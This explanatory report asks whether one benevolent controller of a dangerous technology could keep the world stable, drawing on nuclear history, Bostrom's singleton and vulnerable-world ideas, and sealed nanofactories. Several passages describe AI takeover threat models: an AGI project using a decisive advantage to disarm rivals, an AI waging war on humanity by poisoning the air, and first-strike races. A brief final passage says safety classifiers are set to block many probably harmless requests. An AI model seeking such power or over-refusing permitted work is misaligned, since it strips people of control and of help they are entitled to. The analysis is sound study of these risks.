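# Can one benevolent controller of a powerful technology keep the world stable? The argument, the objections and the nuclear precedent

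## What would it mean for one controller to hold a transformative technology?

Some technologies may be too dangerous for everyone to have. One proposed remedy is for a single well-meaning body to keep the dangerous part and share the benefits, roughly as a few states keep nuclear weapons to themselves while many others run reactors. People have debated such arrangements since 1945, first for the atomic bomb, later for machines that would build things atom by atom, and now mostly for artificial intelligence (AI).

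Suppose one organization owns a machine, about the size of a microwave oven, that can make almost anything from a digital design, including antibiotics, water filters, nerve agents, swarms of tiny drones and copies of itself. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder (2003) considered a similar device and asked who should run it. If the owner keeps every machine under guard, people will die for lack of medicines that would cost almost nothing, and somebody will try to build a rival machine in secret. If the owner gives the machines away, someone will eventually make the nerve agent. The owner could instead give out machines that make only approved products, but then somebody has to decide which products to approve, such as whether to allow surveillance drones, and who will hear appeals from inventors whose designs are refused.

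In this report, a technology is transformative if it is powerful enough to change who can rule, destroy or provide for whole societies. The machine could change all three. Its controller is whoever decides who may use it and for what. That could be a person, a group, a state, a company or, conceivably, another machine.

### From the atomic scientists to AI

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, scientists on the American bomb project sent the Secretary of War a memorandum, the Franck Report (1945). They expected the American secret to last a few years at most. They thought science could offer no good defence against the new weapon, so protection could come only from "the political organization of the world", and they suggested that an international board might begin by rationing uranium ore. The philosopher Bertrand Russell reached a similar view within days of Hiroshima, in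 an article republished by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and enough soldiers to guard them. Albert Einstein wanted to give the secret to a world government, Time reported. In an interview that newspapers summarised under the headline *World Government*, he warned that if the great powers did not set one up by agreement, it would come in a more dangerous form, after a war that left one power on top. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control to the United Nations, without success.

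The question came up again with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler (1986) expected some government or group of governments to be the first to build "assemblers", molecular machines able to make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He called it the leading force and asked what it should do with its lead. Phoenix and Treder's answer, some years later, was a sealed factory controlled by a central authority. In the AI debate, the leading force is usually the first company or government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses the possibility that such a project would become a de facto world government without anyone quite planning it.

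### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency has at least two powers: it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that taxed the whole planet but could not stop a coup would not qualify, nor would someone safe in an impregnable fortress who had no say over anything beyond its walls.

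A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI much better than people at nearly all mental tasks) that nothing else was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom's oddest example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can spot and punish those who don't, joining benefits even people who think it is nonsense, so everyone joins. If the code is also detailed enough to steer the world's behaviour towards common goals, it is a singleton, even without a capital city or head of state. Bostrom acknowledges that he is using "agency" very broadly here.

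A singleton could contain many people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions that its inhabitants hardly noticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody dares to hold back alone. Bostrom's definition includes good, bad and neutral singletons.

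### Owning, ruling and handing out

The sole owner of a transformative technology has a monopoly, but is not yet a singleton, because a monopoly does not by itself settle who governs. In August 1945 only the United States could make atomic bombs, and Russell thought its power "immeasurably increased". He also saw how it might turn its lead into something like world rule, by insisting that everyone but its close allies disarm and fighting one or two short wars if necessary. He thought this less desirable than an international authority but better than the destruction of civilised life. He expected the United States to decline, out of respect for international justice.

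How close owning a technology comes to ruling depends partly on what the technology can do. Drexler pointed out that a bomb can only blast things, and that even the most ruthless police have no use for nuclear weapons, though they do have a use for listening devices, drugs and assassins. Nanomachines and AI could help a state infiltrate, seize and then govern a territory or a world, so a monopoly on them would be much closer to government than a monopoly on bombs was.

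Controlled distribution is a further kind of control, in which one body keeps a technology's dangerous capabilities while many people enjoy its benefits. It doesn't require a world ruler. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a weaker, related arrangement for DNA synthesis machines, which might help someone make a pathogen. Instead of letting anybody buy one, governments could leave synthesis to a small number of closely monitored firms that sell it as a service. Researchers would still get their DNA, and no single firm would have a monopoly. Conversely, a world republic could let every household own an unrestricted machine if it had some other way of stopping abuse.

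A monopoly can become world rule if it brings a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. What counts as sufficient depends on the period. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, an advantage that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks as well as present ones. A sect with a plague that could kill billions might still be far from able to rule the world.

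In Forethought's scenario, the governing board of the first AGI project decides what the project's systems value and whom they obey. The systems then improve AI so fast that the project soon has superintelligence while nobody else does. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm the other military powers without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. Other countries might step in early by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. If they did not, the project could still give power back if it chose to, for instance by publishing its models.

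The holder of the advantage may leave it unused. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom has argued that many of the factors that stop human powers from exploiting such a lead would not stop an artificial system. For example, people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might not be.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a course that combines all these ideas. The holder of superintelligence uses its lead to stop every other AI programme by force, then promises to share the peaceful benefits and not to interfere in other countries' affairs. That is a monopoly kept by a decisive advantage, with controlled distribution. Whether it is also a singleton depends on the promise. The holder has the power to protect its supremacy, but Bostrom's definition also requires control over its domain.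 It would lack that control if it really left taxes, borders and laws to others and could not easily take them back, though with such a large lead it probably could.

### When attack is easier than defence

Nobody needs a controller for a technology that protects people better than it harms them. The worrying technologies are offence-dominant, which means that attacking with them is much easier or cheaper than defending against them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, make the idea exact. Let F(A, D) be the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Fix some level of success, S*. One measure of the balance is then

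R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*},

the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would get the attacker to S*. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, R is one third. If $10,000 is enough, R is 100, and the defender is in serious trouble.

R can change with D. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can go round it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, once the gaps are closed. An offence-dominant technology may therefore not stay that way. The balance also depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single balance is worth defining, since "offence-defence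 balance" can refer to how difficult attacks are, how much damage they do, or how much they encourage states to go to war.

That complaint is fair for close cases but matters less at the extremes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that cures for an engineered pathogen would take far longer to develop than the pathogen would take to spread. They conclude that defence-dominant technologies with both civilian and military uses should spread widely and catastrophic offence-dominant ones should not. Drexler expected the same problem with self-copying machines, because dangerous ones would be far simpler to design than systems able to stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The machine in the opening example can fall into both categories, depending on which design someone feeds it.

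### What "stable" can mean

The hope is that a single controller would make the world stable, and that word covers at least three different things.

Stability can mean that no catastrophic use occurs. Bostrom calls the world "stabilized" with respect to a dangerous capability when changes in policing or global governance keep the danger from becoming a catastrophe. He counts as a catastrophe the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, or anything as bad. Stability can also mean that nobody overthrows the controller. Bostrom used this sense when he wrote that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Finally, it can mean that the controller's aims do not drift, so that whoever controls the technology in fifty years still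 wants what the founders wanted.

None of these guarantees the others. The world avoided catastrophic use of nuclear weapons without a secure controller. Nobody has detonated one in war since Nagasaki, even though the United States lost its monopoly in 1949 and the two sides of the Cold War later had some 70,000 warheads between them. Conversely, a tyranny could be impossible to topple and never change its aims, and still be a catastrophe itself. Drexler feared that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers, and that a totalitarian one might then kill them.

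A controller's aims can drift without any destruction or revolt. Suppose the board in charge of the machine begins by approving every useful medicine, and a generation later approves the best ones only for its supporters. A controller can also lose the technology while its aims stay the same, as would happen if the board kept to its charter until a neighbouring army seized the machine.

The controller can also be overthrown from inside, which calling it "the United States" or "the company" tends to hide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower internal dictators. After such a coup, the controller might at first look the same to a foreign government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all global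 power.

### What "benevolent" can mean

People usually call a ruler benevolent for having good intentions. But a controller who sincerely wants everyone to be well can still approve a drug that turns out to cripple its users. Someone who cares about outcomes will judge by results instead, and by that measure a vain controller who gives away vaccines for applause does better than a kind one who makes harmful mistakes. However, nobody can check the results before handing over the technology, and the vain controller may stop giving away vaccines if the applause stops.

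A more demanding reading of "benevolent" requires the controller to answer to the people it affects, who can find out what it decided, object, and get the decision changed. Political philosophers have mostly discussed this as legitimacy. John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano asks that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Hélène Landemore argues, more practically, that many different minds deliberating together outperform individual experts, however able. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies these theories to rule by a superintelligence and concludes that it would fail Rawls's test. If that is right, a machine could have good intentions and achieve good results without being benevolent in this sense, because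 citizens could not follow the reasons for what it did to them.

Drexler warned against confusing "states that wear a human face with states that have humane institutions". The warning applies to any kind of controller, and it suggests that accountability has practical value, since people who can contest a decision have some way of catching a controller's sincere mistakes and gradual drift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues similarly that neither concentrated nor wide access to powerful AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether anyone can contest the decisions. Still, answering to people does not guarantee good results, because a public can vote for something terrible.

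A controller can fail to be benevolent without being malevolent. A malevolent controller wants others to suffer or is indifferent to doing them serious harm. The owner who approved the crippling drug by mistake fits neither description, and would presumably withdraw it on learning what it did.

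## Why might one holder be safer than many?

Even a controller with the best intentions can make terrible mistakes, so there is little point in having one unless having many would be worse. The argument that many would be worse has five steps.

1. Some technologies are offence-dominant, and one use of them, or a few, could cause a catastrophe.
2. If many people or groups each hold such a technology, sooner or later one of them will use it.
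3. Threats of punishment will not prevent this, because some people do not fear punishment.
4. The only reliable protection is therefore to limit who has the technology.
5. Limiting access takes a power strong enough to overrule anyone who tries to get the technology anyway.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on an online forum, makes a version of this argument about AI. Its author expects advanced AI to make very destructive weapons cheap, and expects the cost of training such AI to keep falling. If governments let the technology spread early, they would later have to watch many more people, by more intrusive means. The author thinks deterrence won't help much, because it breaks down as the number of armed parties grows.

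The conclusion falls some way short of a singleton. A police force can overrule any burglar in its city without governing the world. Most of the disagreement is over whether attack has such an advantage and whether limiting access requires a single holder.

### Easy nukes

The best-known argument for taking the danger seriously is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which he introduced by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

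Szilard might try to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. The American government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery themselves. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Before long extortionists, nihilists and the curious would be destroying cities, and states would respond with informers, house raids and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

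Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

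That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter them.

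Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. A stronger claim would be hard to support. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the hypothesis covers every technology people might ever invent, in every combination, and nobody can test them all. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if governance does not improve. He thinks many technologists take the friendly world for granted, as he did for most of his life.

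Nielsen's own doubts come from past surprises. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also estimates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion costs about $50,000 wholesale. The energy therefore wasn't what made the first bombs so expensive, and one can't rule out in advance that there was a cheaper way to build them.

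He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with oxide. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the deserts alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and soon afterwards any of them could do it. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. Even so, the example shows that a vulnerable world could look safe to its inhabitants for a very long time, though it isn't evidence that our world is vulnerable.

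### Which dangers would a single holder remove?

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and a single controller would not help equally with all of them.

Easy nukes are a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. How easy it must be depends on how much damage each attempt does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

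In a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can do the damage, but they have strong reasons to do it. His example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because nobody could find all its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missiles hard to see coming, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unhurt, and each side would have known that the other knew it. Type-2b covers cases in which millions of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, for example if the climate were so sensitive that normal emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

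A Type-0 disaster happens through bad luck. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A similar mistake in a riskier experiment could kill everyone.

A controller that kept the dangerous technology from everyone else would remove the Type-1 and Type-2a dangers, the latter because a first strike requires a rival. To remove the Type-2b danger, it would also have to regulate ordinary life. It would do nothing about Type-0, which Bostrom defines as the case where even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, wrongly believing the benefits to be worth the risk. But it would reduce a related danger, which Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If a hundred well-meaning laboratories each judge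 for themselves whether an experiment is safe, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all of them, so adding holders adds risk even if none of them is malicious.

### Policing and world governance

Bostrom considers several gentler remedies and finds them too weak to rely on. Stopping technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones is worth trying, but it doesn't help if no protection is ever invented. Making people less destructive helps surprisingly little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the next black ball will require one willing user or ten thousand. Halving the number of willing users matters only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

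The two remaining remedies are preventive policing that can stop any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act, and global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives to cheat. Easy nukes would mainly require policing, while a safe first strike would mainly require governance. A pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would require both, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

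Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The system might have to be built in advance, since a dangerous discovery could leave only days or hours to respond. On this argument, a single superpower could provide the governance needed if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots and leaves open whether they would be desirable on balance.

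The policing might also make more enemies than it catches. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence for how large that part is, but the objection has some force, because the system must never miss an enemy of the regime who can't be deterred. Ćirković would rather researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that they can find the black balls and avoid inventing them.

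### What else could a singleton settle?

A world with a single highest authority could do more than prevent misuse. Bostrom had earlier listed four problems that may be impossible to solve while many independent powers remain at the top. The first is dangerous arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. Another is a race to colonize space, in which, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, competing settlers would use up resources that everyone might have shared.

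Another danger is extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive lead and uses it to seize enormous wealth or harm everybody else. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could share the gains more fairly. The winner of such a lead might well become a singleton too. His argument therefore supports agreeing on an authority early, but it doesn't support rule by whoever gains the lead.

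The last problem is that evolutionary competition favors whatever survives and multiplies, whether or not people value it. A singleton could change which traits succeed, but it would have to last a very long time and be right about what is worth keeping.

### A sum, with invented numbers

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the many-holders argument into a formula. Let E be the number of holders who can end civilization, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is the end, the chance that civilization survives y years is

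C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose 100 holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of catastrophic use. The chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99 per cent. Suppose instead that a single controller has a 5 per cent chance of being bad from the start and, if good, a 0.5 per cent chance per year of going bad. The chance that this controller is bad from the start or goes bad within 50 years is 1 − 0.95 × 0.995^50, or about 26 per cent.

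The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over 50 years for different numbers of holders, compared with 26 per cent under the single controller.

| Holders | 0.1% a year each | 0.01% a year each | 0.001% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

A hundred holders are as risky as the single controller when each holder's yearly risk is about 0.006 per cent, or one in 17,000. If each holder's risk is lower than that, the hundred are safer. Nobody can measure a risk that small when the technology doesn't exist yet and the holders haven't been identified.

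Real risks are also correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that every holder's yearly risk is 0.2 per cent and an even chance that it is zero, perhaps because the weapon turns out not to work. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 99 per cent to 50. Differences between known holders have the opposite effect. Sotos notes that, for a given average, unequal risks make survival less likely. If one person acquires the technology in order to use it, the good behaviour of the other 99 does not prevent a catastrophe.

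The estimate for a single controller is also generous. It assumes that the controller keeps everyone else out for 50 years, and that nobody fights a war to create or prevent the monopoly.

The two percentages are also chances of different harms, catastrophe and tyranny. On the first set of figures, catastrophe among many holders is nearly four times as likely as a bad controller, so someone who thought a bad controller more than four times as bad as the catastrophe should prefer the hundred holders. If the catastrophe is extinction, few people would think that, except perhaps about a controller who wanted to cause suffering on a vast scale. If it is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, the lower end of what Bostrom counts as a catastrophe, the view is easier to hold, because the survivors could rebuild, unlike the subjects of a permanent tyranny. Bostrom observes that a failing state today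 may be overtaken or invaded, that some of its people can leave, and that the rest can copy better-run neighbours, none of which would happen in a bad singleton.

Sotos tried to put real numbers into his formula. He counted about 1.5 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques over eight years, some 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He concluded that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilization. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of doing so, the chance of catastrophe would reach 1 per cent in about ten years. If a million people had the means, perhaps because hospital staff engineered viruses to treat cancer, each person's yearly chance would have to stay below one in a billion to keep the risk that low. Publishing on genetics takes much less ability than building and releasing a plague, as Sotos partly concedes,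 but the calculation shows how little malice could endanger civilization when E is large.

### Does attack keep its advantage?

All these calculations assume that nothing stops an attack once someone has decided on it. But defensive technology also advances, and some writers think it keeps pace. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* is a reply to one of them, Maxwell Tabarrok, who found no long-run trend in the share of the world's people killed in war over several centuries, even though weapons had changed enormously. Tabarrok suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves, which gives them a strong reason to invent protection against their own weapons.

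The reply gives four reasons to be less reassured. Deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, since a war in which defence has the advantage can last for years and kill enormous numbers, as the First World War did. A temporary advantage for attackers may do permanent harm, because a people that has lost everything to a conqueror gains nothing when the balance later recovers. An AI at war with humanity might not need protection from its own weapons, since it could, for example, poison the air without much harm to itself. And the worst wars have been getting deadlier since 1600. A commenter has a good explanation for this trend, which is that wars used to be local and now involve much of the planet at once, so they may be no deadlier for the countries that fight them.

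None of this evidence bears very directly on the many-holders argument, which is mostly about small groups. A state that invents a plague has a population to protect from it. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, held no territory and did not plan to govern anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks.

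A more general case for optimism is that dangerous technologies have antidotes. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immunity could each deal with bioterrorism without a surveillance state. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, it is safer to develop many technologies at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the danger or along with it. Faster progress would also shorten any period of exposure. And regulation can restrict the wrong people. If the United States banned a cheap laser method of enriching uranium, companies making reactor fuel would obey and North Korea would not.

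This works well for dangers that have an antidote, but the dispute is about whether all dangers have one. An antidote must also reach people in time. Sotos writes that, against a new pathogen, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the disease takes hold. He adds that if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the world could be exposed for a million years. Drawing faster from the urn would shorten that period but also bring on the attacks sooner.

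Evidence about particular fields is mixed. In biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. It is less clear who has the advantage in software. Defenders may eventually repair every flaw, as War on the Rocks explains, but many power and water systems run for years without repairs because they can't be switched off or the firm that wrote their software no longer exists. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports the analyst Andrew Lohn's view that AI will help people design less vulnerable systems but will also give them more systems to defend, and more complicated ones.

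But defence has to work against every weapon that could cause a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this "a very strong requirement" and does not expect the world to meet it by speeding up defensive technology. If there were ten such weapons and defence had an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding against each, it would succeed against all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. The forum essay on concentrated power makes the same point with the examples of an attacker who launches two pandemics at once, or who avoids a missile shield by putting a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. The essay also claims that spending on defence must grow exponentially while spending on attack grows linearly, but it gives no model for this, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models heavy investment tends to favour defence.

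A controller faces the same requirement, because limiting access protects people only if it works for every dangerous technology, including ones the controller has not thought of, and against every secret laboratory. In Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, no government could have kept glass and batteries from everyone. Even if defence must win everywhere, that alone does not show that control would do better.

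Some scholars doubt that a technology has a fixed balance between offence and defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that a technology's effect depends largely on strategy and politics, and that even a missile shield can be destabilizing, though it treats biotechnology as a partial exception. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are likely but short and comparatively cheap. This result is about governments that weigh costs, so it offers no reassurance about a cult with a plague.

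### Why one holder and not a few?

The argument supports the claim that a few holders are safer than many much more strongly than the claim that one is safer than a few. If each holder carries the illustrative risk of 0.1 per cent a year, six holders have about a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe over 50 years, the same as the single controller. Nine holders, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, have about a 36 per cent chance. Modest changes to these invented numbers would reverse either comparison.

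*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even a few holders of self-improving AI would be unstable, because whoever first hid, built up strength and struck would probably win, so everyone would have a motive to go first. The author thinks a handful of governments might survive this for a while but not indefinitely. A commenter objected that if striking first wins so easily, the first government to have such a system could just as easily stop the others from getting one. The author replied that it might succeed only with great bloodshed, and that decent people would hesitate over this for longer than ruthless ones. If so, there is pressure towards a single holder, but it favours the ruthless.

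Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from similar premises in *Superintelligence Strategy* but reject a bid for monopoly. They accept that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, and they want to keep AI chips and weapon-making systems away from terrorists. They argue, however, that satellites would see an American superintelligence project in the desert, and they do not believe China would wait for it to succeed. They would rather have several great powers deter one another by threatening sabotage, with each keeping the technology from smaller groups. On this view, as in the original argument, limiting access takes superior power, but several states can have it.

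One reply to the forum essay rejects the premise that wide access to cheap weapons is bad. (It also disputes how kindly the few would treat everyone else, which depends on their character.) The reply argues that a small group will never be able to defeat the strongest powers but may be able to hurt them, which gives rulers a reason to take ordinary people seriously. Peasants began to count in politics once they could learn to shoot knights. The historical point has some merit, but a peasant could aim a gun at a knight, while a pathogen that spreads around the world would kill the peasants as well.

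## How could the benefits be shared while the danger is held back?

A controller can limit access to a technology and still let people benefit from it. To do so, it has to keep the dangerous capability in one place, offer everyone else a restricted form, and stop others from building unrestricted versions. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 took roughly this approach to atomic energy. The sealed nanofactory, which Phoenix and Treder published in 2003 through their Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, is the fullest early design for a machine that people could keep at home.

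### The sealed nanofactory

Earlier work had placed regulation of nanotechnology on a single scale, from a total ban to no restrictions. Phoenix and Treder proposed regulating the nanofactory and its products separately. A factory that can build anything can also build more factories, so it needs very strict control. Most of its products need only the sort of safety checks that consumer goods already get. A car made by a nanofactory, for example, can't build anything, so an inspector can judge it like any other car.

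In Phoenix and Treder's nanotechnology design, the molecular tools are fixed inside a box and depend on its power supply. Many people had instead pictured trillions of free-floating microscopic robots, which would be easy to steal and hard to track. The tools in the box make very small blocks, which the machine joins into larger blocks and finally into a finished product. All orders go through one interface, which rejects any unapproved product design.

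The simplest way to enforce this would be to build a fixed set of safe designs into each factory, but then the owner could never add a new medicine, and a patient thief might take the machine apart and reprogram it. Phoenix and Treder preferred a permanent connection to a central controller. Inventors submit designs to the controller, which adds the approved ones to a central library with a cryptographic signature, a code that the factories can check and outsiders can't forge. A design may carry conditions, so that a factory makes a surgical tool only at a doctor's request, for example, or an unfinished invention only for its inventor. When somebody orders a product, the factory checks the signature and requests permission before it starts. It also reports its own physical state, so that the police can arrest anyone who tries to open it. A factory that loses its connection could disable itself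 permanently, and the controller could remotely switch off a whole model line if someone found a security flaw in it.

Restricted design software is meant to keep all this from stifling invention. Designers would work with blocks a thousand atoms long on each side, several times smaller than a bacterium. A block can contain a motor or a computer, and people could build almost anything from them. But the blocks are too big to do the molecular work that a new nanofactory would require. Phoenix and Treder thought that even children could safely invent robots this way. Software could approve many simple designs by checking, for instance, how much energy they contained, and any responsible adult could earn a certificate to work on more powerful ones. Only products that manipulate molecules would need close supervision from the start.

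Each copy of a sealed factory has the same restrictions, so the factory can safely copy itself, and the copies cost almost nothing. Phoenix and Treder wanted them to be cheap and common for safety as well as kindness. If people knew that a machine could make medicines for pennies but could not get one legally, they would turn to a black market in unrestricted factories. Phoenix and Treder also expected a second, independent project to be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. They thought the way to discourage such a project was to leave people little reason to want one.

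That works well for a hospital or a manufacturer but badly for a government that wants weapons, because the sealed factory will not make them. Phoenix and Treder said that somebody would have to monitor research closely, but they did not explain how anyone would do so in a country that objected.

The seal also has to hold everywhere. Phoenix and Treder thought they could make it "virtually unbreakable" with techniques already used in smart cards and digital phones, and soon to be used in digital rights management. The comparison with digital rights management isn't very encouraging, since programmers had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999. Breaking the seal on a factory would have much worse consequences. Phoenix and Treder cite an estimate that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. If someone obtained one unrestricted factory, and it and all its copies kept duplicating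 at that rate, there would be more than 16 million of them after a day, given enough power and raw material.

Even if the factories were perfectly sealed, someone would have to decide what they may make. "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might," Treder told the Foresight Institute. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, he asked for a special administrative system for molecular manufacturing. According to Nanotechnology Now, he thought an international system might take as long as twenty years to set up and that the technology could arrive sooner. The technology hasn't arrived yet, so nobody has tried the scheme, but AI companies have tried something quite like it.

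### AI on its maker's computers

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. A company can publish the weights, after which anyone with enough computing power can use the model as they like. Alternatively, it can keep them on its own computers and let customers send in requests over the internet. The customers then get answers but never the model, rather as if the nanofactory stayed in the controller's building and posted out the products. The company can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are public, it loses those options permanently, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

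In one respect, such a model is less tightly restricted than the sealed nanofactory, which makes only what is on an approved list. The model is useful largely because it can answer requests that nobody foresaw, so its maker has to pick out the dangerous ones as they arrive. This is difficult in computer security, where a company looking for flaws in its own software may ask much the same question as a thief. The American company Anthropic uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to catch dangerous requests. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Phoenix and Treder hoped for an unbreakable seal, but Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model's safeguards perfect.

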